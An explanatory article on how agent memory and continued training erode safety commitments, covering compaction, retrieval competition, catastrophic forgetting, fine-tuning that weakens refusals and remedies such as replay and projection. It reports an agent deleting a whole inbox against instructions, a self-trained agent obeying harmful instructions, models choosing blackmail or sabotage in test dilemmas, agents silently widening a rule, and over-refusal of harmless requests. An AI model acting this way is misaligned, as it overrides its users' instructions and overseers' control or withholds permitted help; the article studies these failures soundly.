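# Letting agent memory learn new concepts without eroding earlier safety commitments

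## What is an agent's memory, and how can a commitment in it erode?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text how text continues. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can also act. For example, it might read a request, search a mailbox or edit a file, read the result and take the next step. Many agents now also have persistent memory, which is whatever they carry from one task or session to the next. This can include notes on a user's preferences, summaries of old conversations, strategies that worked and, in some systems, changes to the model itself.

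Agents also work under commitments, which are constraints that somebody set earlier. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and an employer adds its own rules. A commitment erodes when its effect on the agent's behavior weakens even though nobody entitled to change it decided to do so.

Persistent memory makes erosion a practical worry. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that it is fairly easy to argue that an agent is behaving safely if it resets after every task, because it is enough to show that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls have permission. That argument fails once old records can influence or authorize the next action, because the problem may be in something the agent stored months ago.

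### Three places where the past is kept

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one turn of the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*. The operation *R* reads whatever seems relevant from the memory *M*, and the model π, with weights θ, picks an action *a* given the current goals *g*. Then *U* updates the memory, using the action, the environment's feedback *o* and any reward-like signal *r*. In most designs *U* appends new entries and also summarises, merges duplicates and deletes. What the agent writes to memory affects its later actions, which affect what it writes next, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

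Information from the past can enter these equations at three points, which match the three kinds of memory that *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes. The weights θ hold what the model learned in training. The context window is the text the model reads at a given step, including instructions, recent conversation and tool results. It has limited room, and it steers the output without changing the weights (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026). The external store *M* is a separate collection of records that can grow for years. To search it, a program commonly turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meaning. The program then copies the few records nearest to the current request into the context window. Other systems rank records by the words they share with the request, and some combine the two methods.

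Most agents in use run on frozen weights. Their behaviour still changes because, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, a fixed model that retrieves different notes will choose different actions. What the model can do without its notes stays the same. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects that an agent that learns only by writing notes starts every session from the same weights, however many notes it has. For safety training, this is partly reassuring, since writing a note cannot damage anything in the weights.

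### Trained norms and stated rules

Commitments are stored in the same places. Some are trained norms, which developers put into the weights. For example, a model with ordinary safety training will usually refuse to disclose a customer's social security number, whichever company deploys it and whether or not anyone has told it to refuse. A stated rule exists only in text the agent reads, such as the system message (standing instructions that many frameworks keep in context throughout), a user's message, a memory entry or a policy document fetched by a tool.

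*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant with a single standing order, never to email anyone outside the company. This rule will be the example from here on. Suppose an agent keeps the order as a note in its external store and obeys it. Some weeks later it learns the concept "partner firm", which nobody had in mind when they wrote the rule. A contractor called Northgate is a partner firm, and its staff attend project meetings and appear in the shared calendar. Sending Northgate a delivery schedule violates nothing the model learned in safety training. Without the rule, an assistant would send it at once and serve its user well by doing so.

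Chen's experiments show how completely such a rule depends on its text. Each of the nine test tasks pairs a constraint with a later request that would break it. Five of the constraints are arbitrary company rules, such as the email ban or a $100 limit on purchases, and four are norms that models tend to hold from training, such as not switching off audit logs. Across seven models, the violation rate, or the share of test episodes in which the agent did what the constraint forbids, was 47% when nobody stated the constraint and 0% when it was in view. When the surrounding program then replaced the older history with a short summary, a step called compaction, the rate rose by 50 percentage points for the company rules, which existed only in the text, and by 6 for the trained norms, which were also encoded in the models' weights.

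Trained norms are still at risk. Further training can damage them, and some agents do update their weights. Even when the weights are frozen, behavior also depends on the text in the model's context, so a trained norm could lose influence over what the agent does.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

A memory with finite capacity has limited room for new learning. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains that brains store new memories in the same synapses as old ones, and the old ones must not fade too quickly. The problem of learning new things while retaining earlier learning is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Its most severe form in artificial networks is catastrophic interference, the sharp loss of old learning when a network trains only on new material.

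An agent can easily do well on stability or plasticity by giving up the other. For example, an office agent that ignores everything it hears about Northgate is perfectly stable but of little use. Ding and Wu (2026) therefore score the two separately in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*. Plasticity is the agent's accuracy on test questions where it should have accepted a valid update, and stability is its accuracy on those where it should have kept what it had. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes a gap between them. Perfect plasticity with a stability of one half gives 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a plain average.

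*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) argues that an external store relocates the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones, rather than resolving it. Adding a note overwrites nothing, so old and new notes can coexist permanently. But an old note affects the agent's conduct only if the search brings it into the context window at the right moment, and it competes for that place with every note the agent has written since.

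*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) tested this with a frozen model that worked through 200 tasks of one family, storing lessons as it went, and then 200 of another family with the same store. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows short instructions, the first family mixed going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, while the second consisted entirely of searches for an object. When the system stored each lesson as a separate entry, the agent's success rate on the searches was 15 points higher than that of an agent that had practised only searching. But when it returned to the first family, it did 10 points worse than before it began the searches. Its old lessons were all still stored, but hundreds of newer, nearly identical tips on how to search a grid ranked above them when the agent consulted its memory, so it no longer saw them. The paper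 calls this functional forgetting.

The measured size of the effect is only a rough guide, because the study covers two environments with one pair of task families each, a single word-matching search method and two runs per condition. Bundling the lessons of each episode into one entry removed the loss in BabyAI but led to a smaller gain on the new tasks (9 points). The general argument is more reliable than the numbers, since it assumes only that the context has a fixed number of places and that the number of candidates for them grows.

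If an agent's memory is in an external store, a better search can find a note that an earlier one missed, whereas knowledge in a model's weights is much harder to recover once training has overwritten it. This advantage shrinks in systems that merge and summarise their notes, because that destroys records. It shrinks further when the external memory is itself a neural network in constant training. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that this design only moves catastrophic forgetting to another component.

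Unreliable retrieval harms an agent's commitments more than its know-how. A tip is worth storing even if the agent retrieves it only nine times in ten, but a prohibition retrieved at that rate leaves about one in ten of the requests it applies to unguarded.

### Four routes of erosion

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four conditions that a record must meet to be useful: the store preserves it, the search finds it, the agent uses it, and its use has the right effect. The rule against outside email can fail to meet any of them.

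The simplest way for a commitment to erode is for its text to be deleted, usually because some process classed it as old or unimportant. Du gives a hypothetical example in which an agent handles 50 interactions a day and summarizes its history as it goes. After a week, the history has been summarized at least three times, and a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly has dropped out because it came up only once. Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the real one, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*, the agent deleted everything, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote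 that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

A rule can also stay unchanged in the store but have no effect, which may be called neglect. Suppose a colleague asks the office agent to send Northgate the revised schedule. The search returns the three best matches, which are notes on Northgate's project lead, the schedule, and the file format Northgate prefers. The rule "Never email anyone outside the company" mentions neither Northgate nor schedules, so the search misses it. Even when a rule reaches the context window, the model may not act on it. Du notes that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

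Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, measured these two failures separately, on 50 travel-planning scenarios with a search that returned three notes. Under word matching, adding eight notes on unrelated matters did little harm. The search still returned the right note every time, and the agent followed it in 82% of cases. Adding eight notes that gave competing answers on the same point cut retrieval of the right note to 34%, though the agent followed it whenever it was retrieved. With embeddings, the search returned the right note 54% of the time, and the agent followed it in 74% of those cases. So what the other notes are about matters more than how many there are. In these trials, however, the right note was a recent valid update, and the competing notes recorded an older state of affairs. In the mirrored trials, where the agent should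 have kept an established state, success held at 92% under word matching and fell sharply, to 54%, only with embeddings and directly conflicting notes. A long-standing rule may therefore be harder to displace than a recent change to it.

Habit is different because the agent may still have the rule in front of it. Suppose it has handled a hundred requests for documents and distilled them into a procedure: find the contact, attach the file, send. The procedure is specific and has always worked, but it doesn't include checking where the recipient works. Xiong, Lin and colleagues, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe "experience-following behavior" in agents that store and retrieve their past executions. Hu and colleagues found a close parallel in their other environment, the simulated household ALFWorld. Their agent first learned tasks of the form "put X in Y", then "put a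 clean X in Y". It succeeded at 71% of the later tasks when it had full records of the earlier ones, against 80.5% for an agent without them. The old records had no step between picking the object up and putting it down, and the agent missed the extra condition. Nearly all the damage was in cases the model could not solve unaided, where it relied most on what it retrieved. Replacing the full records with short abstract lessons turned the loss into a gain of 6.5 points. The experiment measured task success, so it doesn't show whether habit erodes prohibitions in the same way.

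The last way a commitment can erode is through a shift in meaning. The store keeps the rule word for word, the search finds it and the agent applies it, but the rule's words now cover different cases. After the office agent learns what a partner firm is, it writes itself a note that Northgate's people are part of the team. When it next reads "anyone outside the company", it no longer counts them as outside. A check that the text is intact would find nothing wrong, and the agent, if asked, could say in good faith that it follows the rule.

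Some memory systems make such shifts more likely because they are designed to link new notes to old ones and let the new notes change how the old ones are described. Rewriting also tends to blur distinctions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models group experiences wrongly and apply lessons too broadly, and that each rewrite builds on the errors of the one before. In one comparison, agents that kept rewriting their notes in place reached 43.2% accuracy, while agents that only kept the raw records reached 76.6%. Those notes were lessons for solving problems. A company rule is more vulnerable in one respect, because the agent's daily work produces no error signal when the meaning of "outside" has changed.

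### Erosion and authorised change

Rules are also supposed to change. Suppose the office agent emails Northgate on a Friday. If the company's compliance officer exempted partner firms on Thursday, the agent acted correctly, but if the agent worked out the exemption for itself, the rule has eroded. The email is the same in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by finding out how the agent arrived at its reading of the rule and who authorized it.

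Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues find that most memory systems explicitly represent only a record's stored value. They describe a well-governed record as having seven further fields, including its authority (what permitted it to influence action), its scope and its provenance (where it came from). They also propose a condition called authority monotonicity, under which a record may influence an action only while a current, unrevoked authority covers it, and that authority may narrow over time but never silently widen. In the office example, the agent's own conclusion that Northgate belongs to the team could not expand the set of people it may write to. The compliance officer's amendment could, and the old wording would stay on file as a superseded version.

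An agent without such fields has to judge a note by its wording. In the travel-planning tests, an invalid note that read like a recent passing remark misled the agent in at most 2% of cases. The same sort of note misled it in 23% of cases with word matching and 12% with embeddings when phrased as a lasting update, and in 26% and 14% when phrased as an authoritative correction. A sentence in an email from Northgate saying that the company has revised its policy on outside mail would be a note of this kind. The agent can also make the opposite mistake. If the officer's amendment is genuine, but a dozen old notes repeating the ban crowd it out of the search results, the agent will keep refusing to send mail it is now supposed to send.

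## Why does new training damage what a model already learned, including its safety training?

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its weights, so teaching it something new can also change its answers to questions it already handled well. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) recounts a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 addition facts that involve 1, such as 1+3 and 7+1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 facts that involve 2. After five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the first set had dropped to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and after 15 it was zero.

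People forget more gradually than models do. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly as they learned the new ones.

The addition lessons don't contradict each other, since the answer to 1+3 doesn't depend on the answer to 2+3. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) points out that networks forget old tasks even when they have enough capacity for both old and new, and would have learned both if trained on them together. So the forgetting comes from how training changes the weights when the old examples are absent.

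### A network with two weights

A network with only two weights can show the effect. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose earlier training left the weights at (1, 0). For the old input (1, 0), the network correctly outputs 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. New training must now teach it to output 0 for the input (0.6, 0.8), where it currently outputs 0.6.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A program computes how the error on an example would change if each weight moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers, called the gradient, shows which way to move the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient here is the error times the input:

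$$g = 0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.36,\ 0.48)$$

A step of size 1 subtracts this from the weights, leaving (0.64, −0.48). The new input now produces 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, as required, but the old input produces 0.64 instead of 1.

The weights (1, −0.75) would have satisfied both lessons, so the lessons were compatible and the update caused the damage. The old answer depends only on the first weight, and changing only the second would have been enough to learn the new lesson. But the new input also passes through the first weight, so the update changed that weight too. The gradient was computed from the new example and contains no information about how the old answer depends on the first weight.

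The old answer fell by 0.36, which is the error on the new example (0.6) times the overlap between the two inputs (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6). If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would have stayed at 1. French argued that overlap between a network's internal representations is largely responsible for catastrophic interference. Networks that represent each input with only a few active units forget less, but they generalise less well to new cases.

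A small change to the weights can still do harm. Of all the weights that satisfy the new lesson, (0.64, −0.48) is closest to the starting point, at a distance of 0.6. The pair that also preserves the old answer is 0.75 away.

### Replay, penalties and projection

The obvious remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, following the damaging step with a step on the old example moves the weights from (0.64, −0.48) to (1, −0.48). Another step on the new example then moves them to about (0.87, −0.65). If training keeps alternating, the network's answer to the old example, measured after each step on the new one, goes from 0.64 to 0.87 to 0.95, and the weights approach (1, −0.75). Dorovatas and colleagues note that replay became the dominant method because it worked well in practice.

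Replay requires storing the old examples, though. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues object in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the amount to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. French describes a method that Robins proposed in 1995 for when the old examples are missing. It feeds random inputs to the network before the new training starts, records the outputs, and replays those pairs. The pairs approximate what the network had learned, but they protect it less well than the real examples do.

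Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed doing without old examples by making important weights harder to move. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task B:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here θ*_A are the weights after the old task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i comes from the Fisher information and estimates how sensitive the old task is to changes in weight *i*. Each weight is in effect attached to its old value by a spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task.

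In the two-weight example, the old answer depends only on the first weight, so F is (1, 0). The penalty holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free, so training ends at (1, −0.75). An equal penalty on both weights would do worse. With λ = 1, the network would settle at (0.82, −0.24), where the old answer has fallen to 0.82 and the new one is still 0.3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. An equal penalty on every weight limited forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task, while elastic weight consolidation limited forgetting and still let the network learn.

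The example makes the method look better than it is because the old input uses only one weight. If the old input had been (0.6, 0.8), both weights would have counted as important, and the penalty would have resisted even combined changes that leave the old answer the same, because *F* has one number per weight and can't represent that only a certain combination matters. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that the penalty's suitability for longer sequences has been questioned in later work.

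Projected gradients address the matter of combinations directly. Farajtabar and colleagues store, for each of a sample of old examples, the direction in weight space that would change the network's answer most. Before each new step they remove from the gradient whatever part lies along those directions:

$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_i \frac{g \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i$$

where the *v* are the stored directions, adjusted so that they are perpendicular to one another. In the two-weight network there is one such direction, (1, 0). Removing it from (0.36, 0.48) leaves (0, 0.48), and the step leads to (1, −0.48). The old answer is still 1 and the new one has improved from 0.6 to about 0.22. More steps bring it to 0.

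Farajtabar and colleagues compared the methods on five shuffled-digit tasks in a row. After the fifth, accuracy on the first was 60.6% with plain training, 64.5% with elastic weight consolidation and 79.5% with their projection. A variant called A-GEM, which needs less computation, reached 85.5%. It stores old examples and stops the new gradient from raising the average loss on them. Training on all the tasks together gave 93.2%.

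Projection takes a lot of memory, because each stored direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights. Storing 200 directions for a model with 8 billion weights would take 1.6 trillion numbers. Each lesson also leaves less room for learning. The two-weight network has one free direction left after the old lesson and none after the second. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that these methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of old and new tasks overlap heavily. In a deep network, the stored directions are also accurate only near the old weights, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that large training steps made their method worse.

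Sometimes the lessons really do conflict. If the new example paired the old input with the answer 0, no pair of weights could fit both examples. A training method could then only favour one example over the other, and somebody would have to decide which.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development. A company that then fine-tunes the model, continuing the training on its own data, risks the same kind of forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen saw when they trained a network on the ones addition facts and then on the twos. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nothing in the data is harmful.

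In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety training as catastrophic interference, with safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on harmless material and measured the violation rate, here the share of harmful requests with which the model complied. The rate varied about tenfold with the material. It was 66.0% after 5,000 school maths problems, 46.4% after 10,000 Python exercises, and 6.2% after 5,000 film-review sentences that the model had to label as positive or negative.

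An agent that keeps learning in its weights would go through many rounds of new training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on code completion, German news summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders, and tested each resulting model with 240 plainly harmful requests. Averaged over the six orders, the violation rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral, which had weak safety training to begin with. No order brought either model back to its starting rate. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, held up better, going from 2.1% to 8.5%.

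The order of the datasets made a large difference. Training on science questions first raised Llama's violation rate to only 10.4%, but sequences that ended with science questions finished at 47.7% on average. A developer who tests each new dataset on a fresh copy of the model could therefore badly underestimate how much it will raise the violation rate of a copy already trained on other data.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages don't apply to the much larger models now in use. But the direction of the effect is well supported. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on maths problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

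Another result from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado hints at the cause. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. After fine-tuning, it refused 11.1%, averaged over three of the orders. The model had become more willing to comply in general, which makes sense if nearly every example in the new data shows a request followed by an answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism that produces refusals, and that this explains why refusals are both fragile and recoverable. French describes a similar early finding by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who showed that a network that seems to have lost its old knowledge can often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss went deeper.

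### How well the remedies protect safety training

Alssum and colleagues tried the standard remedies on the same model. The projection method, A-GEM, uses stored refusals as the old examples. The replay method, Dark Experience Replay, stores harmful requests with the scores the safety-trained model gave each possible next word, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. Learning without Forgetting uses no safety examples and keeps the model's internal activity on the customer's data close to what it was before fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of maths problems solved after fine-tuning on the clean maths data.

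| Method | Violation rate after maths | After code | After maths with 10% harmful examples | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 8.7% | not tested | 23.8% |
| Projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 20.4% |

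Each family of methods has limits. Elastic weight consolidation left most of the damage from the maths data and cut the model's coding score from 20.7% to 8.5% on the code task, so it failed on stability in the first case and on plasticity in the second. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also found that its effect varied across models, and that Llama-3.1 ended up less safe, with a violation rate of 40.2%. Projection worked almost perfectly on clean data but weakened when the lessons really conflicted, with a tenth of the examples teaching the model to comply with harmful requests. Learning without Forgetting held up when a tenth of the data was harmful but collapsed to 55.6% when a fifth was.

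Replay worked best and needed few stored examples. The maths run used 250 stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data. With only 50, the violation rate on the partly harmful data was 3.5% instead of 2.3%.

But "replay" can mean two things, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested separately with the same 500 stored examples. One method trains the model on stored requests paired with written answers, which are refusals for the harmful requests and helpful replies for the harmless ones. The other, distillation, trains the model to match the scores it gave before fine-tuning started. On Mistral, written answers cut the violation rate from 52.1% to 1.0%, but they also raised the share of harmless, alarming-sounding requests that the model refused from 13.0% to 66.4%. Distillation left both rates near where they began, with violations at 46.7% and refusals of those harmless requests at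 18.1%.

Distillation therefore preserves a model's existing behavior, good or bad, while training on written refusals teaches it new behavior. This also explains why Dark Experience Replay looks so much better in the study by Alssum and colleagues. It uses the same kind of distillation, but their model had just been through thorough refusal training, so it had good behavior to preserve. Distillation is the right tool for preventing erosion, but it won't strengthen safety training that was weak to begin with.

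A developer who watched only task scores would have missed this. Mistral's code completion score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method, including the one that left it refusing two thirds of those harmless requests. The mix of stored examples also matters. Raising the share of harmless requests among them from 30% to 50% cut Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two orders tested, but increased its violation rate by 1 to 6 points.

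Inspecting a model's internals cannot yet replace testing its behavior. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that largely controls refusal, and *RefusalGuard* protects safety by preserving such structure during fine-tuning. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the direction isn't a reliable indicator of safety. It moved much further under training on written refusals than under distillation, even though written refusals gave the lower violation rate. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after training on written refusals, so the second model was still refusing through some other mechanism.

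*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* filters the new training data instead. It reports that examples with unusually large gradients do the most to reverse safety training, and that leaving them out lowers violation rates. Just capping the size of each update helped little, which fits the two-weight case, where the direction of the step caused the harm.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

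All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers someone else has prepared. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools. They used both reinforcement learning and supervised training, with dozens of settings for each. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. They then tested abilities outside the training, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their older abilities almost intact, while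 the supervised models lost some of theirs as they improved on the new task.

Their explanation concerns how far the model's outputs move. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi\right)\right]$$

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the retrained one, and the average is over prompts *x* from the new task τ. Across training methods, models that diverged more from the original also forgot more. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. How much the weights changed did not consistently predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it can only strengthen answers that the model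 already gives with some probability, whereas training on prepared answers may push the model toward ones it would almost never have produced.

Supervised training can limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does, depending on the answers it trains on. In the small network, the researchers could identify the correct answers closest to what the original network tended to produce, and supervised training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model that had already learned by reinforcement worked as well as reinforcement learning. Self-distillation is similar because its targets come from an earlier version of the model. Dark Experience Replay uses that version's scores on stored requests, Learning without Forgetting uses its internal activity on new data, and Robins's 1995 scheme uses its outputs on random inputs.

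This doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safe for trained norms. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test refusal among the older abilities. Also, a divergence measured on the new task can miss changes in the model's answers to other inputs. In the two-weight network, (0.64, −0.48) and (1, −0.75) give the same answer to the new input, so any divergence from the original measured on that input is the same for both, but only the first spoils the old answer. If the new task is maths, the divergence isn't measured on harmful requests.

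In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested systems that train on tasks they generate themselves. One of these, Absolute-Zero, invents coding problems and learns by reinforcement from its attempts to solve them. Safety scores fell in every model trained on self-generated data. In two 200-step runs, tested every ten steps, the decline was gradual and cumulative. Several of the models were base versions without the usual safety training, so they had less to lose. SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its training around its recent failures, is a clearer case. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

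Such agents are also harder to protect with the remedies above. Shao and colleagues point out that when an agent generates its own training data, developers have fewer chances to add safety examples to that data.

### Does safety training that teaches reasons last longer?

Some kinds of safety training may be more durable than others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could reach a goal by blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant not taking the unethical option reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, worked at least as well, and the model trained on it also scored better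 on a broader audit of its conduct.

Those figures show how far the training generalises, not how long it lasts. Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence by training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well, then putting them through reinforcement learning. The gains survived, and the models' behaviour kept improving. But behaviour also improved in a comparison model that had not been trained on the documents, so the reinforcement learning itself encouraged good behaviour. This made it a much gentler test than a long course of maths or code training with no safety content. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which reports on alignment training designed by AI agents, acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

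An old result gives some grounds for hope. French reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference in highly regular domains by first training the network on a random sample from the domain. Later examples then resembled what the network already knew, so learning them did little damage. If a model refuses because of general considerations that also come up in its everyday work, ordinary training might rehearse those considerations, whereas training on maths problems would not rehearse a bare refusal. This conjecture would be easy to test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on refusals alone and another on refusals with reasons, stop when the two have the same violation rate, and then fine-tune both on the same maths and code.

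## How does adaptive resonance theory add categories without overwriting old ones?

The remedies described so far try to limit the damage in a network where one update can change any weight. An adaptive resonance theory (ART) network instead keeps each category it has learned in a separate group of weights. A new input can change a group only if it closely resembles what that group already holds. If it doesn't closely resemble any group's contents, the network starts a new group.

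Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 to explain how brains learn quickly about a changing world without losing what they learned before. In this account, the brain compares sensory input with what a learned category predicts. If the two agree closely enough, they sustain each other long enough for learning to take place, a state Grossberg called resonance. In 1987 Gail Carpenter and Grossberg published ART 1, an algorithm that applies the idea to patterns of zeros and ones. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended it to features with any value between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes Fuzzy ART as arguably the most widely used ART model.

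Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen argue that networks which learn from their errors can't safely learn an example in one step, because that means reducing its error to zero regardless of the effect on earlier learning. In the previous section, one full step fixed the two-weight network's new answer but spoiled the old one. Such networks need small steps and many repetitions. They also tend to blend a rare event with frequent ones that look similar, even when its consequences are different.

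### Fuzzy ART step by step

The algorithm first recodes the input. If *a* is a list of *M* features, each between 0 and 1, complement coding appends what each feature lacks to reach 1:

$$I = (a,\; 1 - a)$$

The input (0.9, 0.8) becomes (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2). The numbers in a coded input always add up to *M*, here 2, so no input counts for more just because its features are large.

Suppose this is the first input the network has seen. It creates category 1 and stores the coded input as that category's weights, *w* = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2). The next input is (0.6, 0.7), or (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3) after coding. The network now ranks its categories with a choice function:

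$$T_j = \frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{\alpha + |w_j|}$$

Here ∧ means taking the smaller of the two numbers in each position, the vertical bars mean adding up the numbers inside them, and α is a small positive constant. For category 1, the smaller numbers are (0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which add up to 1.6, so *T* is just under 0.8. Category 1 wins because it is the only category.

Winning doesn't yet allow the category to learn. The network checks how much of the input the category accounts for, and compares the result with a threshold ρ between 0 and 1, the vigilance:

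$$\frac{|I \wedge w_J|}{|I|} \ge \rho$$

Here the match is 1.6/2 = 0.80. If vigilance is 0.75, the category passes and its weights change:

$$w_J^{\text{new}} = \beta\,(I \wedge w_J^{\text{old}}) + (1-\beta)\,w_J^{\text{old}}$$

With the learning rate β set to 1 (fast learning), category 1 becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If vigilance is 0.90, category 1 fails the vigilance test. The network then sets it aside while this input lasts (a reset) and tests the category with the next highest *T*. If no category passes, the network creates a new one with the weights (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3), and category 1 keeps its old values.

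Vigilance therefore sets how coarse the categories are. At 0, everything can merge into one category, and at 1, every distinct input gets its own, which amounts to memorising the inputs. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen give the example of a system that could learn general categories, such as faces and dogs, at low vigilance and individual faces and dogs at high vigilance.

### How far a category can drift

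Fuzzy ART lets old categories change, as category 1 did when it absorbed the second input, but it limits how much. To picture the limit, think of each category as a rectangle. The first half of a category's weights gives the lowest value of each feature among the inputs it has learned, and subtracting the second half from 1 gives the highest. The weights (0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2) therefore describe the smallest rectangle that contains both inputs, with opposite corners at (0.6, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.8). With more than two features, the rectangle becomes a higher-dimensional box.

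Let *u* be the low corner and *v* the high corner. When an input *a* arrives, the top line of the match test works out as

$$|I \wedge w| = \sum_i \min(a_i, u_i) + M - \sum_i \max(a_i, v_i) = M - S$$

where *S* is the total side length the box would have after stretching to include *a*. Dividing by *M*, the size of every coded input, gives a match of 1 − *S*/*M*. Requiring this to be at least ρ gives

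$$S \le M(1 - \rho)$$

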